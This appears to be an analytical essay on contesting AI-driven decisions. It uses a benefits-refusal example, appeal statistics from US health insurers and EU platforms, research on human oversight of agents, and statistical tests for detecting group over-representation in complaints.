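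Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model their own what-if questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the model and earlier disputes. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private data from it. The arrangement is expensive, but a case worker who has already helped twenty freelancers will probably know what to ask first.

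The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn a decision, while Huang and Grote ask only what should trigger a review. The man who could have had his loan by asking for 38 more can't demand the money, but he has a decent case for asking a person to review the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such an oddity can be a starting point, but a weak one, since most models make errors somewhere. The two papers differ more over the decision maker's motives. Freiesleben and colleagues' account works best when an institution wants to get its decisions right, and they leave open who should supply the evidence when it doesn't. Huang and Grote expect a conflict of interest from the start, which is a good reason to let the freelancer see the file itself and not just the agency's summary.

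### A refusal argued step by step

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi et al., 2024) treats contestation as an exchange between two sides. The system has a model (M), a method for explaining its decisions (E) and a redress method (R), which can revise how the model decides. The person objecting has a ground generator (G), which supplies her reasons. This might be her own knowledge or another AI system that argues for her. Both sides need a means of interaction (I). She can contest the output, the reasoning that led to it, or the model as a whole.

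Their example, a loan applicant with career breaks, adapts easily to the freelancer. Suppose the model behaves as if it followed three rules. A claimant has a "verified income" if she has sent in her records and earns about the same each month. The agency pays claimants whose verified income is below the limit. It refuses anyone without a verified income. The freelancer has sent in her records and her average income is below the limit, but her earnings vary.

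1. The model (M) refuses her claim.
2. The explanation method (E) gives the reason that her income is unverified. She asks why, which the interaction method (I) allows, and learns that her earnings varied from month to month.
3. She looks for grounds (G) and sends her tax return, which shows what she earned over a whole year.
4. The agency replies that the tax return is for last year. She sends this year's bank statements, which show the same pattern.
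5. The agency accepts this. Its redress method (R) changes the first rule so that tax and bank records can verify an irregular income. The model runs again and pays her.

If the explanation had stopped at "unverified", she might have sent the same records again and got the same refusal. The follow-up question gave her something to dispute. The redress also corrected the system, because the agency changed the rule instead of making an exception for her. To contest the rule for everyone, a person needs an explanation of how the model treats claims in general. Leofante and colleagues suggest that a manager or regulator might spot a bad rule from such an explanation.

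Computational argumentation, the technique they recommend, represents a dispute as a set of arguments that attack or support one another and calculates which ones survive. The tax return attacks the refusal, the agency's reply attacks the tax return, and the bank statements attack the reply. Nothing attacks the bank statements, so the reply fails, the tax return stands and the refusal falls. A record in this form would show which point the agency lost on, making it more useful for finding similar cases than a file marked "overturned". But someone still has to judge whether the bank statements answer the reply. In the paper, they argue for a position but do not test a complete system, and they expect that building one would take considerable engineering work.

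### When the model can't give its true reasons

The exchange works only if the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its decision. Otherwise, the freelancer may appeal against a rule the model never used. This is a serious problem with language models. If the agency asks its model why it refused her, the model will generate a fluent reason that may have little to do with what caused the refusal. A sceptic could conclude that nobody can meaningfully contest a language model's decision.

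The sceptic is right that the model's own account is poor evidence of its reasoning. But the freelancer can do without it, because none of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues accept requires a look inside the model. She can still contest:

- **The input data.** If the agency gave the model the wrong income, or left out the second page of her form, the refusal has a bad basis whatever the model did with it.
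- **The procedure.** The agency's records should show whether it sent the model all her documents and whether the caseworker who confirmed the refusal ever opened her file.
- **Consistency with a stated rule.** If the benefit rules average income over twelve months and her average is below the limit, the refusal breaks the rule, and the model's reasons don't matter. A published behaviour specification can serve the same purpose for an assistant.

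What-if tests also work on an opaque model. A language model can give different answers to the same file, so the agency should run each version several times. If the model approves payment nine times out of ten when her income is spread evenly over the year, but only once out of ten when it isn't, the irregularity probably counts against her. I trust this comparison more than any reason the model writes for its decision.

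Opacity is most harmful where no clear rule exists. If an employer wants "suitable" candidates, a rejected applicant has no stated rule to check the rejection against and may never learn the real reason for it. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that it may be questionable to automate a decision at all if decision makers can't support contestation.

### Four ways to object

| Means | When a person can use it | What it can change | What it leaves behind |
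|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal form | After the decision | The decision, if the reviewer has the authority | A case file with her grounds |
| In-product report, such as a flag or thumbs-down | After the output | Usually nothing for the person reporting | A signal, often without a reason |
| Correction in conversation | During use | The model's next answer | A chat log, if the company keeps and reads it |
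| Stopping or undoing an agent's action | Before the action takes effect, or soon after | The action itself | A log entry, if anyone keeps logs |

Of these, only the appeal form reliably counts as contestation in the strict sense, which means making a demand to an identifiable body. It is also the slowest and takes the most effort. Correcting an assistant in conversation takes seconds and may produce a better answer, but the model can make the same mistake with the next user. A company could turn its report button into a means of contestation by asking for a reason, issuing a case number and requiring a named team to reply.

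The person operating an agent can stop it without grounds or anyone's agreement, but no one else can stop it. The caseworker could stop the benefits model from sending a refusal, while the freelancer learns of the refusal when the letter arrives.

### How often people stop or correct an agent

Most of the evidence on these controls comes from programmers, who use agents to write code and run commands. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. They pushed back afterwards in 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The researchers used language models to label the data, after comparing the models with human experts. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, so other users may well object less.

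On these figures, people object about ten times as often after the agent has finished as while it is working. Objecting afterwards is fine for draft code, which the developer can throw away, but not for a deleted database.

Many agents therefore ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. A controlled study is more worrying. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, but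 110 got past both the check and the tester.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most permission requests with that automated check. The testers were also working in a test environment and not on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Still, these caveats don't easily explain the decline over a session, and smaller studies also report lapses in oversight. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to often approving requests without much thought when in a rush. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people that users often don't notice when their oversight lapses. Some users skip the requests altogether. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

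People seem to look harder at a plan than at a single command. Users reject 39% of the plans Anthropic's agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect taste or a change of mind, but a plan gives the user something to compare with what she wanted. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at key milestones. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends asking users only about risky actions and providing checkpoints so that they can undo mistakes they didn't catch in time. It also found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

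The caseworker who confirms one refusal after another is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers, and there is little reason to expect her to catch the 700 wrong ones. The agency could instead delay each refusal for two weeks and send the claimant the figures it used, so that the claimant can correct them before losing any money. Undoing a refusal later is worse, because back payments make up for the missed money but don't reverse an eviction.

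## How contested decisions are reviewed

The freelancer has written to the benefits agency to say its refusal was wrong, and enclosed her tax return and bank statements. The agency has to log the letter, decide how urgent it is, give it to someone who can reverse the refusal, and explain the result to her, all by a deadline. If she loses, she needs to be able to appeal to someone outside the agency.

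### From the letter to the decision

Intake should ask only for her name, the decision she disputes and what she thinks is wrong with it. The agency can find most of the rest in its own files. A stricter form would save reviewers' time by deterring people with no case, but it would also deter people who have a case and can't describe it well. Clear rules on what people may contest probably save more time. User Rights, a Berlin body that settles disputes between social media users and platforms, received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, around half of them because they fell outside the law it works under. These figures come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, who work for User Rights and for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice.

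Urgent cases should come first. US health insurers already follow a similar rule for *prior authorization*, the insurer's approval that patients need before some treatments. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), a brief from a health-policy research organisation, insurers in 2025 had to decide standard requests within 14 or 15 days and urgent ones within 72 hours. A request generally counts as urgent if the ordinary wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. These limits apply to first decisions, but the same test would suit benefit appeals, where the danger might be eviction or going without medicine. People would soon learn to call every appeal urgent, so the agency could ask for one piece of evidence, such as a landlord's notice. Starting with the appeals that look strongest would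 correct more errors in the first week, but someone would have to judge the cases before reviewing them, and people who write well would get their money first.

The reviewer needs the record and the power to overturn the refusal. National Law Review reports that the company fined after 171 complaints had used a system that deactivated people's accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings. This cut them off from paid work, and no human had assessed the cases. The article adds that routinely approving a system's recommendation is unlikely to count as enough human intervention.

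For the freelancer's claim, the record should contain her form and documents, the figures and instructions the agency gave the model, the output, and the version of the model that produced it. The vendor may have replaced the model since, and rerunning her claim on the new version wouldn't show what went wrong with the old one. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they use in their decisions, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The dossier would extend the record that courts examine when they review an agency. Abiri would guarantee reviewers access to material about the model whenever the reasons for a single decision depend on it. A reviewer handling a single claim will seldom open a dossier, but if it showed that the model had tested badly on irregular incomes, she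 would have a good reason to trust the bank statements over the model.

Abiri also asks for letters that use the terms of the published rules, connect them to the facts and answer the person's main points. The freelancer's letter should therefore explain whether the agency accepts her bank statements and, if it doesn't, why not. A standard paragraph would be quicker to send but wouldn't help her decide whether to take the case further. Eder and colleagues point out that a well-reasoned decision against a user may spare her a lawsuit she would probably lose.

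Without a time limit, the agency can defeat an appeal by leaving it in a queue. Abiri wants short, published limits and does not want the agency's silence to count as refusal. Counting silence as approval would speed the agency up, but the agency would then pay people more or less at random whenever it fell behind. A compromise would be to send the case to an outside reviewer once the deadline passes. Very short limits are also dangerous, because a reviewer with ten minutes for each file will mostly confirm what the model decided.

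Reviewers inside the agency are fast and cheap, already have the files, and can order payment the same day, but their managers may prefer fewer reversals. Abiri would therefore separate a company's internal appeals unit from the rest of the organisation and let people appeal further to an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. Outside reviewers have less reason to protect the organisation, but they depend on it to hand over the record and to carry out any decisions that aren't binding. Abiri warns that review is only for show if the provider controls which cases the reviewer may hear.

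### Whether human reviewers catch errors

All of this assumes that a human reviewer will usually notice when a decision is wrong. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require. He thinks such policies can also do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the human who checks it. He would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that their proposed oversight works.

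Much of the evidence concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, is consistent with these results.

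Errors should be easier to spot in an appeal than in these experiments. The radiologists and testers had no warning that a particular case was wrong, but the freelancer's reviewer has a letter that identifies the disputed point and documents to compare with the file. Errors are also probably more common among appeals than among refusals in general, so the reviewer has more reason to stay alert. Neither experiment included an appeal, so it is unclear how much these differences help.

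The agency can test its own reviewers by mixing refusals it knows to be wrong into their normal work, much as Anthropic did with the dangerous command, and counting how many they overturn. If they overturn only 20 out of 50, roughly 60% of justified appeals are probably failing. The agency can also have reviewers work out the claimant's income from her documents before they see the model's figures and reasons. They will know from the appeal that the model refused the claim, but they won't be able to copy its calculation.

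### Review by a second model

A second model costs little per case and doesn't get tired, so the agency could run it on all 10,000 refusals each month without waiting for appeals. Anthropic's automated check caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, which seems to support this approach, but the danger was visible in the commands themselves. If the freelancer's file lacks her bank statements, a model that only rereads the file has no evidence against the refusal.

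Suppose the second model flags 80% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the correct ones. It would flag 640 + 920 = 1,560 claims, and human reviewers would find 640 errors by looking at less than a sixth of all refusals. Now suppose it learned from the same past decisions as the first model and is also unreliable on irregular incomes, so that it flags only 10% of those 700 errors. It would find 70 of them and 80 of the other 100, 150 in total. The agency would see the second check catching errors every month and might well conclude that few remained.

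A second model from another vendor, trained on different data, would probably share fewer errors with the first. Even so, letting the second model send additional cases to human reviewers is safer than letting it dismiss appeals by itself, which EU law already forbids platforms from allowing.

### Appeals against US health insurers

Health insurance provides some of the best public figures on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that these plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for prior authorization that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

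People appeal much less often when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment they have already had. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace where individuals buy insurance under the Affordable Care Act (ACA). Insurers there denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and customers appealed about 263,000 of those denials.

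HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which offer short-term nursing and therapy, often after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) adds the inspector general's figures for two kinds of care that cost more. A first refusal delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average.

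| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, in full or in part |
| Medicare Advantage, standard prior authorization, largest insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes), same measure, 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| ACA marketplace, same measure, 2025 | Not reported | 43% |
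| ACA marketplace, claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% by KFF's percentage, 37% by its counts |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% |

The 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers and standard requests, so the lower rate for Medicare Advantage doesn't mean appeals have become harder to win.

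A success rate of 95% doesn't prove that nearly all the refusals were wrong, because patients and doctors choose which refusals to appeal and will tend to choose the ones they can win. Some appeals succeed because the doctor adds a missing document, in which case the first refusal may have been reasonable. Insurers may also have a reason to give in. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF explains that losing there hurts the plan's quality rating.

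To learn how many refusals are wrong, someone has to examine a sample that doesn't depend on which refusals patients contest. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reviewed 250 prior authorization requests that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused in the first week of June 2019 (Becker's ASC Review, *13% of denied prior authorizations met Medicare requirements, HHS says*). The sample was random (American Hospital Association, 2022), and 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

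That year, patients appealed 7.5% of refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals, so insurers reversed roughly 6% of all refusals. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, about half of the wrong refusals stood. The comparison is rough because a sample of 250 has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Automatic outside review may also help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more of their refusals than Medicaid and marketplace insurers, whose upheld refusals don't automatically go to an outside reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that insurers may examine an appeal more carefully when an independent reviewer will see the case next. But the patients and treatments also differ, and appeal success rates within Medicare Advantage ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to over 90% at Centene in 2025. There is clearer evidence that few people seek outside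 review when it isn't automatic. Marketplace customers took only about 4% of their failed appeals to an outside reviewer in 2024. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to outside review.

Nobody outside the insurers knows how many of these refusals came from an AI system. KFF notes that insurers already use proprietary automated systems that the public knows very little about. One contractor, naviHealth, processed half of the nursing-facility requests. LeadingAge, a trade association for providers of care for older people, states that naviHealth uses an algorithm to decide them. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals on appeal, which is close to the overall 95%. The highlights of the inspector general's report raise concerns about contractors' training and oversight but don't mention an algorithm. The figures are therefore good evidence of how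 people use appeals but not of how often AI makes mistakes.

### Appeals against platforms in the EU

Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports the European Commission's February 2026 figures on complaints and disputes under the Digital Services Act (DSA). In two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about major platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. Agence Europe dates these disputes to the first half of 2025, when 99% of the platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms and conditions. The totals don't separate automated decisions from those of human moderators, so the 30% isn't an error rate for AI.

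The outside bodies have become busier since then. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which Hughes runs, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. Its main difficulty is getting the material it needs from platforms. More than 5,000 eligible disputes that year concerned suspended accounts, but platforms supplied enough material for the Centre to review fewer than 150 of them. In October 2025, Dawn reported that YouTube had supplied no content and that the Centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. According to The Sun (Malaysia), YouTube replied that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards necessary for sharing users' data.

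Missing records also distort the reversal rates. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. But in two-thirds of its decisions on restricted content that the platform should have supplied, it lacked full information, and it nearly always decided for the user. Where it carried out a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform in 72.1% of cases. Appeals Centre Europe made over 7,000 default decisions without seeing the content. In the roughly 3,000 cases where it saw the content, it found for the user 59% of the time. The rate also depends on the kind of content. The Centre's *Transparency Report* (2025) gives a rate of around two-thirds for posts about restricted goods and services, and more than half for adult nudity and sexual activity, counting only the content it reviewed.

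Platforms don't have to follow User Rights' decisions, and some rarely do, so deciding for the user when a platform withholds the content encourages cooperation less than a binding decision would. Eder and colleagues report that content ended up as User Rights had recommended in close to 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms, including cases where User Rights agreed with the platform. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta.

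The dispute bodies have some interest in presenting their work as necessary, since platforms pay for the proceedings. HateAid (2025), an organisation that supports people facing abuse online, tested the same rights from the user's side. Between April 2024 and July 2025, it examined 301 reports of illegal content on five large platforms, 134 internal complaints and 50 proceedings before four outside bodies. It concluded that the DSA risks failing to protect users unless there are clear standards, enough resources for supervision and consistent monitoring of the platforms.

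Some disputes can be settled without a ruling if, at the start of a case, the outside body sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reverse its decision. This step settled 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, although the share was about 2% at one platform and more than half at another. The benefits agency could similarly let the caseworker who opens the freelancer's letter pay her at once if the bank statements settle the matter.

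### How many errors appeals reach

Each month, the benefits model wrongly refuses 800 people and rightly refuses 9,200. Suppose 10% of the first group and 2% of the second appeal, making 80 + 184 = 264 appeals. Perfect reviewers would overturn 80 of them, or 30%, although only 8% of all refusals are wrong. The other 90% of wrongly refused people, 720 in all, would get nothing because they didn't appeal. If reviewers caught only half of the errors appealed to them, 760 wrongly refused people would get nothing.

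The agency sees only the 264 appeals and 80 reversals, which could result from very different error rates, depending on how many of the wrongly refused people appeal.

| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal | Wrong refusals in total | Error rate among refusals | Reversal rate on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 160 | 1.6% | 30% |
| 10% | 800 | 8% | 30% |
| 5% | 1,600 | 16% | 30% |

A critic who cites the 30% as the model's error rate is therefore mistaken, and so is an agency that treats everyone who didn't appeal as satisfied. Trends are also hard to interpret. If appeals fall by half after an update, the model may have improved, or the agency may have made the appeal form harder to find.

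### Who has to do the work

Relying on appeals puts the burden of correcting an error on the people it has already harmed. The freelancer has to understand the refusal, collect documents, write a letter and wait, while short of money. Most people in a similar position don't appeal. In KFF's 2023 survey, only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal. People who are ill, fear the agency or can't read the language well are probably the least likely to appeal, including some of those who most need the money.

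The agency could review refusals without waiting for people to appeal. At 20 minutes each, 10,000 reviews would take more than 3,300 hours a month, or about 20 full-time staff. That would use up much of what the agency saved by automating. It could limit the reviews to claims that a second model flags or where a mistake would do the most damage. Reviewing only the 1,200 refusals of people with irregular income would take 400 hours and could uncover 700 of the 800 errors, but the agency doesn't yet know to look there. Medicare Advantage uses a cheaper version, in which the second stage of an appeal is automatic. Patients don't have to fill in another form, but they still have to make the first appeal themselves.

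Representation moves the work of appealing to someone better able to do it. Doctors can appeal for their patients, and organisations can use the DSA's dispute bodies. Hughes describes more than 1,000 disputes that three organisations brought about posts platforms had left up. The Appeals Centre overturned 68% of the decisions it reviewed, and the results confirmed failures that the organisations had already raised with the platforms. But the posts stayed online in the vast majority of these cases. In the benefits example, a welfare-rights group that raised the appeal rate among wrongly refused people from 10% to 30% would add 160 justified appeals a month. The remaining 560 people would still be without their money, many because they had never heard of the group.

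A random audit doesn't depend on anyone complaining. The agency, or preferably an outside auditor, picks 300 refusals at random and reviews each one in full, asking claimants for documents when the file has too little information. About 24 should turn out to be wrong, which would put the error rate between 5% and 11%. The audit would take little more work than the 264 appeals, and the agency would get an estimate it can't get from appeals, as well as 24 people to pay. To reach the other 776 people wrongly refused, it has to work out what the errors have in common.

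## Finding a systemic fault in many complaints

The freelancer's file shows that the model got her claim wrong, but not whether it makes the same mistake with other people, because a scanning fault or a mistyped figure could have produced the same refusal. Reviewers can miss a pattern even across many files, because each reads only a share of them. If ten reviewers share the agency's 264 monthly appeals, each sees about eight from people with irregular income and eighteen others, and nobody has the job of comparing the irregular-income cases across reviewers.

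*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares two very different American systems for collecting complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. The researchers know of no enforcement or legislation based on the bureau's complaints as a whole, although academics have found worrying trends in the data. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by two federal health agencies, collects reports of possible side effects. Its staff look for side effects that are reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, and a single report seldom matters much. Dai and colleagues know of no public system in mainstream use that looks for patterns in reports about AI in this way.

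### What a complaint record must contain

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists what the designers of a reporting system must decide: which events count, what information a report contains, who must or may report, and who receives the results. The information in a report matters most for finding patterns. The benefits agency's reviewers already need the first three items below, and finding patterns also requires the last two.

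| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Model version | Checking whether complaints began with an update |
| Input, including instructions and documents | Rerunning the case, and comparing it with similar ones |
| Output | Seeing what the model actually decided, and any reason it gave |
| Group, such as type of income, age band or local office | Checking whether some people complain more than others |
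| Outcome of review, with the reason | Separating the model's errors from other causes |

According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), developers need the model, its version, the location and the access channel (such as a website or another company's product), but most existing forms for reporting faults in AI systems have a field only for the model's name. The number of fields ranges from 7 on OpenAI's form to 53 on one from MITRE, a research organisation. Longer forms speed up the work that follows a report but discourage people from submitting one.

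The agency can largely avoid this trade-off because it already has everything in the table except the outcome and can attach it to the appeal automatically. Outsiders can't do this. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which gathered 185 reports, asked relatives which platform the affected person had used and when the harm happened, but few relatives would know the model version.

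The version matters because a new model can suddenly change what people complain about. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, found a jump in Reddit posts about model changes when OpenAI released GPT-5. An analyst who pooled complaints from before and after such a release would attribute the faults of two models to one.

The agency should also record outcomes in some detail. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent whose team linked each of 107 comments to an investigation record and sorted the results into six categories. One category covered software fixes, and another covered cases where the system had worked as designed but the clinician had expected something else. The agency should at least distinguish appeals where the model misread the evidence from appeals where the claimant sent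 new evidence.

### A group's share of the complaints

With such records, the agency can check whether some group files more than its share of complaints. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) present a statistical test for this that the agency can run as complaints arrive.

1. The agency lists the groups it wants to test. They can overlap, so one person may count as a freelancer, a woman and a client of the northern office.
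2. For each group, it works out the base share *m*, the group's share of everyone who could have complained. Only refused claimants can appeal a refusal, so for people with irregular income *m* is 12%.
3. It chooses a factor β (beta), which sets how much over-representation should cause alarm. With β at 1.5, the question is whether people with irregular income file more than 18% of complaints in the long run.
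4. After every complaint, it counts how many have come from each group so far.
5. It flags a group when that count passes a threshold.

For *t* complaints and *k* groups, the threshold is:

β · *m* · *t* + *C* · √( 2.07 · *t* · ln( *k* · (2 + log₂ *t*)² / α ) )

The part before the plus sign is the expected count if the group's share were exactly β times its base share. The rest is a margin for chance, which grows more slowly than the first part, so a group whose true share is above the limit will eventually pass the threshold.

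The level α (alpha) caps the probability that the test will ever flag a group that isn't over-represented by the factor β, even if the test is repeated after every complaint. Repeating an ordinary significance test that often will eventually produce a false alarm, so the term with log₂ *t* raises the threshold to allow for the repetition.

Testing many groups creates a similar problem, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. The standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides α by the number of groups, *k*. With 20 groups and α at 0.1, the agency tests each group at 0.005. This raises the threshold only a little, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of *k*.

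The test has two versions, which use different values of *C*. The *finite-sample* version sets *C* to ½, and its guarantee holds for any number of complaints. The *asymptotic* version sets *C* to √(β*m*(1 − β*m*)), which is usually smaller, so it raises alarms sooner. Its guarantee strictly holds only as the number of complaints becomes large, so the researchers require a minimum number before it can flag anyone.

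They also give a third version, the *betting* test. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets, before each complaint arrives, that it will come from the group. The odds are fair if the group's share is exactly β times its base share. If the true share is no higher than that, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into 200 is at most 1 in 200. So with 20 groups and α at 0.1, the test flags a group when the gambler's dollar has become 200. The method adjusts the size of the bets based on earlier complaints.

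### From complaints to harm

A group can complain a lot without being treated worse. To relate complaint rates to harm rates, Dai and colleagues use the ratio of complaints to cases of real harm, which they call ρ (rho). If *R* means "complains", *Y* means "suffers the harm" and *G* means "belongs to the group", then ρ is Pr(*R*)/Pr(*Y*), and ρ_G is the same ratio within the group. The *relative risk* is the group's rate of harm divided by the overall rate, Pr(*Y*|*G*)/Pr(*Y*).

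- By Bayes' rule, the group's share of complaints divided by its base share equals its complaint rate divided by everyone's: Pr(*G*|*R*)/Pr(*G*) = Pr(*R*|*G*)/Pr(*R*).
- A complaint rate is ρ times a rate of harm. The right-hand side is therefore (ρ_G/ρ) × relative risk.
- A flag means that the left-hand side is at least β. If ρ_G is at most *b* times ρ, the relative risk must be at least β/*b*.

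In the researchers' example, β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, so a flagged group suffers the harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

The argument assumes that no group files more than *b* times as many complaints per case of harm as the population does, but nobody can determine *b* from complaints alone. With β at 1.5 and *b* at 2, the bound falls to 0.75, so the flagged group might have a lower rate of harm than average.

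### Vaccines and mortgages

The researchers tried the tests on a case where they already knew the answer. COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. Doctors noticed individual cases in early 2021, and later studies established which group was most affected. The researchers ran the tests on the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order the reports arrived. They used 29 groups defined by age and sex, with α at 0.1. They set β at 2 to allow for groups that file mistaken reports at up to twice the population's average reporting rate.

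| Test | Men aged 18–29, β = 2 | Men aged 18–29, β = 3 | Boys aged 12–17, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 34 reports (22 February) | 70 (30 March) | 256 (10 May) |
| Betting | 61 (23 March) | 80 (5 April) | 241 (8 May) |
| Finite-sample | 69 (28 March) | 111 (20 April) | 530 (30 May) |

All three tests flagged men aged 18–29 first, after very few reports. But the researchers knew to look at myocarditis, while VAERS staff in January 2021 would have had many other symptoms to consider. The order of the reports also mattered. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the asymptotic test flagged some group within 100 reports every time, the betting test about 80 times and the finite-sample test only about 20 times.

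The mortgage test was harder. Journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in American mortgage approvals from 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. The test defined harm as being refused a mortgage despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and it covered 115 groups combining race, sex and age. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. The table gives the average number of complaints before the first flag, with β set to 1.2, and then the true relative risk of the flagged group.

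| Who complains | Asymptotic | Betting | Finite-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 85 (1.62) | 638 (1.70) | 2,002 (1.67) |
| Everyone refused | 69 (1.59) | 519 (1.65) | 1,546 (1.60) |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 60 (1.50) | 403 (1.65) | 1,065 (1.53) |

The tests found groups with a real grievance even when most complaints came from people the lenders had some reason to refuse. I find this the most encouraging result in the paper, because real complaints will include many unfounded ones. But it didn't always hold: with β at 1.6 and complaints mostly from applicants with poor finances, the asymptotic test flagged groups whose relative risk averaged 1.05, which is hardly any excess. This is consistent with the bound, because one group in that simulation filed 2.7 times as many complaints per case of harm as average, and 1.6/2.7 is only about 0.6.

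Raising β also increases the number of complaints needed to flag a group. At β = 1.8, the betting test needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 complaints, and in one scenario the finite-sample test didn't flag any group within 40,000. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it once a group has been flagged, which is statistically valid. They think the betting test best balances speed and reliability.

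### The benefits agency's appeals

People with irregular income file 80 of the month's 264 appeals. Of these, 70 come from the 700 who were wrongly refused (10%) and 10 from the 500 who were rightly refused (2%). The group makes up 12% of the people refused but files 30% of the appeals.

Suppose the agency tests 20 groups with α at 0.1 and β at 1.5. The first part of the threshold is 1.5 × 0.12 × 264, or about 47.5. The margin for chance adds about 28 in the asymptotic test and 37 in the finite-sample test, giving thresholds of about 76 and 84. With 80 appeals, the group exceeds the asymptotic threshold but not the finite-sample one. If appeals keep arriving in the same proportions, the finite-sample test will flag the group after about 340 appeals, early in the second month. If the agency had tested only this group, the finite-sample threshold would have been 78, and the test would have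 flagged the group in the first month. Testing more groups raises the threshold and can delay a flag, which is a reason not to test every attribute in the database.

(The betting test needs the order in which the appeals arrived, so the monthly totals don't settle what it would do.)

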